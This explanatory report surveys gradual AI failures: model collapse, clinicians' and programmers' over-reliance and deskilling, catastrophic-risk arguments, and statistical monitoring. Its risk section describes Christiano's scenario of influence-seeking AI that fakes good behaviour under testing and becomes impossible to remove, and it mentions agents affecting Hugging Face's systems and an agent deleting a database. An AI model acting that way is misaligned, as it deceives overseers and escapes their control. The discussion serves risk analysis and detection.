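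Language models can enter another version of this loop when developers train them on AI-written text collected online. This can cause a deterioration called model collapse. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that rare material disappears first. If a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, a random sample of 1,000 documents will leave it out 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A model trained only on a sample that leaves out the fact can't pass it on to its successors. Ordinary tests can easily miss this, because losing a topic that comes up in one of every 1,000 questions lowers the average score by at most 0.1 percentage points.

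Seddik and colleagues proved, for a simplified model of language, that collapse is unavoidable if each generation learns only from the previous one's output. They also estimated how much synthetic data a developer can safely mix with real data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse does not occur if developers keep the original data and add synthetic data to it.

Later papers have questioned how reassuring that is. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on the accumulated mixture of real and synthetic data can still be worse than one trained on real data alone. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof that collapse persists even in mixtures, and suggests that each generation may need fresh real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse.

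Much of this disagreement comes from different uses of the term, as a simple case shows. Suppose the first model estimates people's average height from a set of real measurements, and each later model learns from the same number of measurements invented by the one before. The errors build up like the steps of a random walk, which is how *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats the problem. After T generations, the typical error, as a multiple of the first model's, is

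√T if new data replace the old, and

√(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/T²) if all the data accumulate.

| Generations | Data replaced | Data accumulated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.28 |

Accumulating the data stops the error from growing without limit, so there is no collapse by one definition. But the hundredth model is still 28% less accurate than the first, which used only real measurements, and that loss counts as collapse under a stricter definition.

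There is strong evidence that training repeatedly on only AI output ruins a model, and fairly good evidence that keeping the original data prevents the worst of the damage. The evidence is weaker for commercial training, where people may filter the synthetic text and add new human writing. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* left both filtering and adding new human writing for future work. Developers who want to keep a supply of real data also have to recognise it, and AI-written text is becoming hard to tell from human writing.

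## Does relying on AI weaken people's ability to catch its failures?

Relying on AI can weaken people's ability to catch its failures in three ways. People may accept an error they could have spotted (automation bias). They may lose a skill because they stop practising it (deskilling). Or they may never learn the skill because AI did the work that would have taught them. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this never-skilling.

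The experimental evidence is strongest for automation bias. Evidence on whether people lose skills is thin and conflicting, and the effect on learning depends heavily on how people use the AI.

All three effects can lengthen the detection lag. If an AI system makes one serious error a week and its reviewer catches half of these errors, the reviewer will take two weeks on average to catch the first. A reviewer who catches one in ten will take ten weeks. Automation bias can lower the catch rate this much even in a skilled reviewer. Deskilling also slows recovery, because staff who take over from a faulty system are out of practice. Never-skilling may slow recovery most, because a refresher course can't restore skills that staff never learned.

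### Accepting wrong answers

Doctors trained to use AI can still follow its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half saw the original recommendations, while the other half saw versions with errors deliberately added in three of the six cases.

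The physicians who saw planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. As Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the trial had no untrained comparison group, so it doesn't show that the course was useless.

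Experience partly protects people from being misled by AI errors. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, automation bias in diagnosing ear infections was greatest among medical students and disappeared among clinicians with at least 11 years' experience.

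People can also miss a problem because the AI doesn't flag it. In another small study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined the same cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 39% with AI and 71% without it.

These experiments contain far more AI errors than most real services would. The harm in practice depends on both the AI and the person:

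share of cases harmed = share where the AI is wrong × share of those where it misleads the person.

An AI's error rate and the share of its errors that people follow can both be small. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). It led pathologists into error in 12 of those 120, or 0.2% of all observations. But a slow-onset failure raises the AI's error rate while its users trust it as much as before. If this AI became wrong in 20% of observations and pathologists still followed one in ten of its errors, it would lead them into error in 2% of all observations.

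People can also gain overall from an assistant that sometimes misleads them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

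The sources helped the physicians accept good advice but also made bad advice more convincing. When the AI contradicted a physician's correct answer, the physician kept that answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers of cases are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign which answers appeared to have support.

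Warnings about doubtful answers may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, again with planted errors in half the cases. Physicians who saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The rating was an average across three language models from different families, so it could still mislead physicians if those models shared the error.

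### Losing a skill: two colonoscopy studies

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025). In late 2021, the centres introduced AI that highlights possible polyps on the screen. Whether a colonoscopy used it depended on the date, so the same doctors still did some without it.

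The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in roughly the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The drop of six percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

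The study was observational, so something other than AI might explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures nearly doubled between the two periods, and the new patients may have differed in ways the records did not capture. The largest falls were at the two centres with the highest initial detection rates, which could partly reflect an unusually good first period. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

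After AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, a lower rate than they had previously achieved without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may therefore overstate AI's benefits, because they compare it with doctors whom it has already made less attentive. But detection would also have fallen, both with and without AI, if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

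A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the endoscopists found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
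|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first and last periods. The less experienced doctors benefited while they had AI, but there was no clear evidence that they had learned to find more polyps without it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval included a fall of up to about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp, so a modest loss is possible.

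Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may become less vigilant while they have regular access to AI and recover after losing it. Even a temporary effect could harm patients in the first days after a sudden outage. A third study, which Pedersen and colleagues cite, found no decline in unaided detection over three years, though doctors may have been improving for other reasons.

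### Never learning the skill

Several randomised experiments have found that AI can hinder learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 17% lower, about four points on a 27-point quiz, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging, which people need to find mistakes in AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

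Quiz scores varied widely with how programmers used AI. Four who had it write all their code averaged 39%, while two who had it write code and then asked questions to understand the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who learned more may have been more able or curious to begin with.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, who performed worse on their own after just 10 to 15 minutes of AI help. In the first experiment, participants solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then everyone attempted three problems without it. Those who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others.

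That gap was probably too large, because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems. This removed weak solvers from the group without AI, while weak solvers with AI could get the answers from it and stay in. A second experiment tested everyone's ability beforehand, and the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% of the problems and the group without AI solving 77%. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarification did about as well as the group without AI.

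AI doesn't always impede learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial with 69 novice programmers aged 10 to 17. Those who used AI did much better work during ten training sessions, and did about as well as the others on a test without it immediately afterwards. In another trial it describes, students who used ChatGPT scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on an unaided orthopaedics exam. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainee surgeons practised stitching kidney wounds while AI showed them an expert's movements, and they kept their advantage when they worked without it.

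People who understand a system less well don't always get worse results at first. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who used coding agents understood their programs less well than people who did not, but were about as accurate when they later had to extend those programs unaided. The agents had written better code, which offset the programmers' difficulty in working with it. That advantage might not help someone trying to find a fault in the agent's code.

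Research on programming is still limited. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found only ten suitable studies of learning outcomes, with 1,069 participants in total, and only four of the studies were experiments.

### Does delegation feed on itself?

If delegating work to AI weakens people's skills, they may want to delegate more, which would weaken their skills further. How far this goes depends on the strength of each link. Suppose that delegating another ten percentage points of the work lowers staff's unaided accuracy by two points, and that each point they lose leads them to delegate two more points of work. The first increase leads to another four points of delegation, then 1.6, and so on:

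total increase in delegation = 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points.

If each lost point of accuracy led staff to delegate five more points instead, the increases would not shrink, and staff would eventually delegate everything.

Researchers have measured some of these links over short periods. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a puzzle experiment in which people used AI more when access cost less, and those who asked for its help did worse once it was gone. The experiments with programmers and fraction problems also support the claim that delegation weakens learning. For experienced professionals, that claim rests mainly on the disputed Polish result.

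There is much less evidence that weaker skills cause people to delegate more. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which less proficient programming students were more likely to seek AI help, but that doesn't show that losing skill makes someone seek more help. In their own study, four participants began by asking one or two questions and ended by having the AI write everything. This fits the idea of a loop, but it happened within 35 minutes, and the programmers might have delegated only because it was convenient.

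None of these studies followed the whole loop in a workplace over years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that this gap is hard to fill because companies' usage data cover many people but don't show what they learn, while experiments measure learning in only a few. The long-term loop is therefore a reasonable inference, and the idea that it could erode human influence across a whole society is even more speculative.

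### What aviation learned

Airlines have dealt with this problem for decades, because autopilots fly most of a typical flight. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew lost control of an aircraft that could still fly, and all 228 people on board died. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration reported an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed.

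Recent practice seems to matter for manual skill. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did.

But flying by hand is only part of a pilot's skill. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their aircraft control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

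Neither study randomly assigned pilots to a practice schedule, so they don't establish how much practice is enough, but they give good reason to expect regular practice to preserve manual control. However, catching an AI system's failures is more like recognising a failed instrument than steering, so drills that only rehearse working without AI may not test people's ability to catch those failures.

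## Could such failures become catastrophic?

AI failures could plausibly contribute to a disaster such as a long regional blackout, because shared weaknesses, dependent services and slow detection already exist. Some researchers argue that the damage could also become permanent. Nobody has observed permanent damage of this kind, so their arguments combine observed mechanisms with forecasts about stronger AI and deeper dependence on it.

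Researchers reserve the term existential catastrophe for a disaster that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. A disaster that kills millions of people but leaves survivors who rebuild does not qualify.

### What would make the damage permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki, in their October 2026 analysis of how AI could fail, distinguish three permanent outcomes:

- Extinction, in which no humans remain.
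- Irreversible collapse, in which people survive but can never regain the capacity for a viable civilisation.
- Permanent disempowerment, in which people may be healthy and even rich but have lost any real influence over civilisation's direction, along with every realistic way of getting it back.

Evidence for a lesser harm doesn't establish a greater one. People live in scattered places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so anyone who claims that a global blackout could cause human extinction has to explain both what would cause the blackout and what would kill its survivors. Slow recovery doesn't prove that a loss is permanent either. A country without a working grid after 20 years might restore it after 30, so anyone who calls the loss permanent has to explain why recovery would never become possible.

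Sienicki and Sienicki also separate the chance of a disaster from the chance that it becomes permanent. In words, their formula is

risk of permanent loss = (chance of disaster × chance that a disaster becomes permanent) + chance of permanent loss without a disaster.

They give no estimates, so these numbers are invented. If the chance of disaster is 10%, one disaster in 20 causes permanent loss, and the chance of permanent loss without a disaster is 1%, then the total risk of permanent loss is 0.5% + 1% = 1.5%. The 1% covers gradual disempowerment. Anyone who studied only disasters would miss two-thirds of the risk in this example.

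The formula also shows why the share of disasters that become permanent can be a misleading measure of safety: it can rise even as the world becomes safer. Suppose a new safeguard prevents half of the recoverable disasters and a fifth of the permanent ones. The risk of a disaster that becomes permanent falls from 0.5% to 0.4%, but the share of remaining disasters that become permanent rises from 5% to about 8%.

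### Christiano's two scenarios

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a slow failure that may lead to a sudden one. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, starts from the observation that measurable goals are easier to pursue. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell how much crime it has prevented. The slow scenario has four steps:

1. Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies, so it improves measured results faster than it advances what people actually care about.
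2. Companies and governments steer by those measures, which drift away from their purpose. A system meant to reduce complaints about the police might eventually do so by hiding failures and discouraging people from complaining.
3. People notice and correct the measures for a while. Then the job becomes too complex for them, and they automate that too, again with a measurable target.
4. Attempts at reform eventually lose out to millions of automated systems pursuing simple goals.

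There is evidence for the first two steps. For example, Epic's first sepsis model looked much better on the company's own measure than on a clinical one. The last two steps are forecasts. Outside researchers could still work out what was wrong with the sepsis model, but Christiano's scenario requires that people eventually lose this ability across most of society.

This would be a slow-onset failure that might never be detected. Christiano expects that people would really get richer for a while and that experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong. Some countries might slow down, but they would fall behind economically and militarily.

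The second scenario adds AI systems that seek influence. Training repeatedly adjusts a model towards whatever scores well, and a model that seeks influence would also score well, because being useful is a good way to gain it. Testing for good behaviour might only teach such a model to look well behaved. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such models, but finds it "very plausible" that training would do so by default.

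In Christiano's scenario, society automates so much that it could not recover if many of its systems failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then knocks out a few of them. Other systems face conditions they never met in training and fail too, and frightened people make further mistakes. Influence-seeking systems also stop cooperating, because they now have more to gain from controlling what comes after the disaster. Christiano thinks this differs from an ordinary accident because people would be left with capable, influence-seeking systems that they probably couldn't remove.

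Correlated errors and cascades are well documented. The argument that the damage would be permanent assumes that training produces systems people can't get rid of, and there is much less evidence for that. OpenAI's agents affected Hugging Face's systems during a test, but this falls far short of showing that a system could become impossible to remove.

Christiano adds that fixing every small problem quickly could be dangerous, because people may then never get the medium-sized warning that would persuade them to pay for a deeper solution.

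### Many small harms and one trigger

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe. In the decisive route, one abrupt event causes the catastrophe. The standard example is a superintelligent system that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to do it. In the accumulative route, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. People usually class many of these disruptions, such as surveillance and misinformation, as social or ethical problems.

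Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, faked videos have destroyed trust in the news, and criminals can attack infrastructure through networks of hijacked household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

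For damage to accumulate, it has to outpace repair. Suppose a country can absorb a shock of size 100, AI-related disruptions reduce that capacity by 5 a year, and repairs restore 3. Then

largest shock it can absorb after t years = 100 − (5 − 3)t.

After 25 years the limit is 50, so a shock of 60 that the country could once have absorbed now overwhelms it. If repairs restore 5 a year or more, no losses accumulate.

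Individual organisations often make repairs after failures, as Waymo, Railway and Amazon did. Those failures were visible and had obvious remedies. Lost trust or political stability may be much harder to restore. Kasirzadeh argues that accumulated damage also weakens a society's ability to correct itself, but leaves estimating the size of that effect to future simulations.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but weak evidence that the damage would be permanent, because economies recovered and the connections that spread the disruption also carried vaccines and aid.

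### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could gradually lose power even without a disaster or an AI system that seeks power. In its account, economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these institutions can't run without them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an order. Companies need workers, who use their wages to buy what companies sell. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century.

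If AI does this work better and more cheaply, institutions could prosper while people do badly. Companies that insist on human decisions would lose to those that don't, and governments would face similar pressure from rival countries. The table lists the argument's six claims and how well evidence supports each.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Economies, cultures and states broadly serve people, but not automatically. | Strong, since history has many examples of both success and failure. |
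| They do so partly because they depend on people's work and thinking. | Moderate. States that live on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens. |
| If they need people less, people will lose influence over them. | A forecast, based largely on comparisons such as the one with oil states. |
| AI will pursue harmful incentives more effectively than people do. | Some. Recommendation algorithms already make content more addictive, but the future scale is a forecast. |
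| Trouble in one institution will spread to others. | Good. The tobacco industry used its money to shape both policy and culture. |
| People will end up permanently unable to command resources or influence events. | A forecast without precedent. |

The argument relies heavily on an imperfect comparison with oil states. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast a government's need for its citizens' taxes. But Norway still needs people to staff its ministries, police and army. No country has ever been able to do without them, so nobody can test the second claim directly.

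The last claim covers two different outcomes. In the milder one, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but no longer decide where society is going. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from widespread AI use through job losses to unmet basic needs. It places much of the necessary protection late on that path, in managing how AI enters society and meeting people's social and economic needs. The harsher outcome therefore happens only if jobs disappear and redistribution also fails.

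### Would people correct course in time?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that there will be time to correct errors. New AI methods may arrive quickly, but organisations have to redesign their work, train staff and satisfy regulators before they can rely on them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore recommend making society resilient, so that it can absorb failures and recover from them, rather than confining powerful AI to a few companies. Confinement could make society more fragile, since many services would depend on the same few models.

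Adoption so far gives this view some support, since physicians took up AI quickly but have mostly used it for paperwork. People also restored service quickly after most of the recent outages.

However, organisations that are slow to adopt a system can also be slow to correct it. Many hospitals, for example, kept using Epic's first sepsis model for years after an outside test showed that it performed poorly. Slow adoption gives people time to fix errors only if someone is looking for them and can act on them.

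Slow adoption also doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument assumes gradual change. It would buy time to respond, and the dispute is then over whether people would still have the means. The usual answer is that they can vote, choose what to buy and demand regulation. Kulveit and colleagues expect each of these to weaken:

- Elections could continue while politicians rely on AI to draft laws and even to explain what the law is. Protest, the traditional last resort, could fail against a state that uses AI to predict and suppress it.
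- Consumers need money, which most people earn by working. Strikes also lose their force when AI can replace the strikers. Owning shares may not be enough, since England's landed aristocracy lost power to industrialists despite its initial wealth.
- Companies can lobby against regulation, and a country that limits AI may lose ground to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore see most limits on AI's influence as stopgaps.

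They also doubt that a healthy institution can always rescue a failing one. If a government taxes AI companies to support everyone who has lost a job, it solves an economic problem, but citizens then depend on a government that no longer needs their work or taxes. This danger is real but not inevitable. Pensioners in many countries live largely on state payments and remain politically powerful because they vote, though that protects them only while elections still decide who governs.

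In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that people in these scenarios are too passive. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that makes matters worse but, Jedlička says, leave out the feedback that would slow the damage. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens today are highly skilled and may organise better. Hollywood's writers, for example, used a strike to demand rules on AI.

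Jedlička expects the European Union's labour protections and China's state control to lead to different outcomes from America's looser approach, which would make a uniform worldwide loss of human influence less likely. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition between countries could still undo this advantage, because the most powerful economies might be those whose people had given up the most control.

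Jedlička's history shows that people resist, but it does not show that they succeed, since the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Jedlička also does not predict a peaceful correction. Supporters and opponents of AI could form hostile camps, and the expectation of very powerful AI might cause serious conflict before the technology arrives. Resistance therefore makes gradual, peaceful disempowerment less likely and a violent crisis more likely.

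Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, and they propose measures such as tracking AI's share of the economy and taxing its revenue. They disagree with their critics mainly about timing. The critics expect people to respond as the harm grows, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that by the time the harm is obvious, people will have lost much of their power to respond.

### A long power failure, step by step

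A hypothetical case shows how much would have to go wrong. Electric utilities on one continent use similar AI models to decide which equipment to repair first. The models slowly get worse at spotting worn transformers, the large devices that change voltage between parts of the grid. Two years later, a severe cold spell pushes demand to a record high.

| Stage | What would have to be true | How plausible it is |
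|---|---|---|
| Equipment wears out unnoticed for two years. | Utilities have no independent check on its condition. | Plausible, since weak AI models have stayed in use for years. |
| Transformers fail in many regions at once. | The models share the same blind spot, and the grid has little spare capacity. | Plausible, given how often models make the same mistakes. |
| Telephones, water, payments and food deliveries stop. | Batteries, generators and stocks run out before the power returns. | Likely if the blackout lasts for weeks. |
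| Engineers can't restore most of the grid for years. | Replacements are scarce, and staff have lost the skill to work without the models. | Uncertain. |
| No effective help arrives. | Other continents have failed too or are at war, or governments can't coordinate. | Speculative. |
| The damage becomes permanent. | No surviving group can ever rebuild, or people can never regain control. | No direct evidence. |

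Switching off the models at the third stage would stop further bad advice but wouldn't repair a single transformer. By then, recovery would depend on whether people could replace equipment faster than it failed. Suppose 1,000 transformers need replacing, factories can make 20 a month, and another 5 fail each month. The time to clear the backlog is

1,000 ÷ (20 − 5) ≈ 67 months,

or about five and a half years. That would be a catastrophe, and very many people could die. Engineers would shorten the worst of it by first reconnecting hospitals, water pumps and the transformer factories themselves.

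If the blackout also cut the factories' output to 5 a month, the backlog would not shrink. This is a feedback loop, since the factories need the power that their own products would restore. But one factory with its own generator, or a shipment from abroad, could be enough to break the loop and start the continent's recovery.

Recovery also depends on organisation. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society can keep its equipment and experts but lose the ability to get them where they are needed. If telephones are down and people distrust official messages, repair crews may sit idle even when usable parts are available. Collapse would be irreversible only if such disorder persisted everywhere and survivors lost both the knowledge needed to rebuild and any chance of rediscovering it. A blackout alone is not a reason to expect this.

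Extinction would require more than the loss of the grid, because some people already live without one and others would adapt. A second cause, such as a war or an engineered disease, would have to kill them all, and the argument for extinction would then depend mostly on that cause.

People could be permanently disempowered even if electricity were restored after a blackout. Suppose the quickest way to restore the grid is to hand full control to a newer AI system. It works well, utilities dismiss their remaining control-room staff, and after some years nobody can run the grid without it. The government could still legally switch the system off, but doing so would cause another blackout.

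Even this dependence need not be permanent. A government could spend ten years training engineers and building a separate control system. The loss would be permanent only if something defeated every such attempt. In Christiano's second scenario, the AI systems themselves would defeat them. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, competition between countries would keep making the attempt too expensive, and citizens would have too little influence to insist on it.

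## How can these failures be detected sooner?

An organisation can detect failures sooner by combining several kinds of monitoring, because each kind can catch failures that others miss. But even good monitoring within one organisation may not reveal a pattern if each organisation sees only a few cases. Laws now require some companies to report AI incidents, though most of these rules suit sudden events better than slow declines.

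### Monitoring inside one organisation

| Method | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous tests on the live system | Faults in servers, routing and settings that a separate test copy would not have | Faults in tasks the tests leave out |
| Fixed test cases with known answers | Changes in how the system answers the same question | Changes in the world, since the cases stay the same |
| Canary releases | Severe faults in a new version, before most users get it | Small or delayed faults, and any that no release caused |
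| Audits of random samples | Common errors that nobody complained about | Rare errors, and errors the auditors also make |
| Tracking of real outcomes | Answers that looked right but turned out wrong | Recent failures, and cases whose outcome nobody learns |
| User complaints linked to recent changes | Problems the testers didn't think of | Harm that users can't see or don't report |

Engineers can detect some failures sooner by sending the same set of questions, perhaps 500, through the live service every hour. Because the questions stay the same, a drop in the score larger than chance would explain means that something in the system has changed. But a steady score doesn't prove that users are getting good answers. A sepsis model tested on the same old patient records would get the same score every year, even if hospitals and patients had changed a lot. Engineers therefore need to add new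 cases while keeping some old ones for comparison. They also need to keep the answers out of the model's training data, or the model may memorise them.

A canary release can only reveal faults that appear in a small group within the trial period. Testing the confirmation requests on 1% of Waymo's fleet, for example, would not have overloaded the remote staff. A canary release also has to cover everything that can change the system's behaviour. Cloudflare was updating its database gradually, but the file the database produced went to the whole network at once.

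Audits can find errors that users never notice, if the sample is random. But if an error affects one case in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including it (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). An organisation can check more of the cases where a mistake would be most dangerous, then adjust its overall error estimate to account for the uneven sampling. Auditors should judge each case before they see the AI's answer, which protects them from automation bias.

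Real outcomes are often the best evidence, but they can take years to arrive, and some never do. An organisation can deliberately collect some of the outcomes it would otherwise never see. In the earlier tax example, choosing some inspections at random would eventually have revealed that both districts had the same rate of fraud. A bank could lend to a few randomly chosen applicants whom its model would reject, although it would lose money on some of them.

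Complaints are much more useful if each one is logged with the software version and server that produced the answer. In the earlier example, a fault in 0.8% of answers added only about 70 complaints to the usual 1,000 a day. If all the faulty answers came from one group of servers, complaints about that group would rise from eight a day to about 80. Engineers would easily notice a tenfold rise, and they would know which servers to check.

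AI agents need faster checks because they can do lasting damage within seconds. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated monitors that watch an agent and stop it or alert a person. It advises the closest monitoring where the stakes are high, the agent can't undo its action, or the agent has wide freedom to choose its tools. The deletion of PocketOS's database met all three conditions.

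Such monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and a badly tuned monitor may overwhelm its users with warnings. This kind of monitoring is also better suited to sudden failures than to gradual ones. If an agent's advice becomes slightly worse over six months, each action may look acceptable, and the decline will be visible only in records of many actions.

### Adding up small signs

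Suppose auditors check 1,000 cases a day and normally find 20 errors. A common rule raises an alarm when one day's count is more than three standard deviations above normal (a three-sigma limit). The standard deviation is

√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4,

so the limit is about 33.3 and the alarm goes off at 34 errors. If a fault raises the average to 25 errors a day, there is only about a 5% chance of finding 34 or more on any one day. The rule therefore takes about 21 days on average to detect the fault.

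This is slow because the rule considers each day separately, and a run of slightly bad days never counts as more than its worst day. A cumulative-sum chart adds the days together. Each day, the auditors update a running score:

S = max(0, S + x − μ − k).

x is the number of errors that day, μ is the normal average, and k is an allowance that keeps ordinary variation from building up. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit, h. k is commonly set to half the increase worth detecting, which here is 2.5, and this example sets h at 22.

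If S starts at zero and the auditors find 26, 23, 29 and 22 errors on the first four days, S goes to 3.5, 4, 10.5 and 10. None of those days would have come near the three-sigma limit, but the chart is already almost halfway to an alarm. With an average of 25 errors, S rises by

25 − 20 − 2.5 = 2.5

a day, so it passes 22 after about nine days (22 ÷ 2.5 = 8.8).

When nothing is wrong, S tends to fall back towards zero, but an unlucky run of days can still cause a false alarm. Lowering the limit speeds up detection but causes more false alarms. The table gives approximate averages.

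| Rule | Time to detect a rise from 20 to 25 | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily three-sigma limit | 21 days | 400 days |
| Cumulative sum, h = 22 | 9 days | 1,000 days |
| Cumulative sum, h = 15 | 6 days | 190 days |

The cumulative-sum chart beats the daily limit on both counts when h is 22. In a service that makes 100,000 decisions a day, the fault causes 500 extra wrong decisions daily, so an alarm 12 days earlier would prevent 6,000 of them if staff acted on it at once.

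One false alarm in 1,000 days is easy to tolerate, but a large organisation may keep separate charts for many sites and groups of users. With 50 charts, it would have to investigate a false alarm about every 20 days.

Checking 1,000 cases a day at five minutes each would also take more than ten full-time auditors. If the auditors checked only 100 a day and updated the chart after every 1,000 cases, detection would take about 90 days.

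The chart is tuned to one size of change. A rise from 20 errors to 22 is smaller than the allowance, and the chart would take about two months to detect it. If errors doubled to 40, the daily limit would usually catch the change on the first day, while the chart would usually need two days. Each rule is better at detecting a different kind of fault, so it makes sense to run both.

The auditors must also keep μ fixed at a level they know to be acceptable, because recalculating it from the latest results could hide a slow decline.

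### Patterns across many organisations

Even a hospital with good records may be too small to detect a fault in a model it shares with others. Suppose 200 hospitals use the same model, each normally finds four missed diagnoses a month, and a fault raises this to five. At a single hospital, one extra case is well within ordinary variation, which has a standard deviation of about two. Across all 200 hospitals, however, the total rises from 800 to 1,000, an increase of seven times the total's standard deviation and far too large to be chance.

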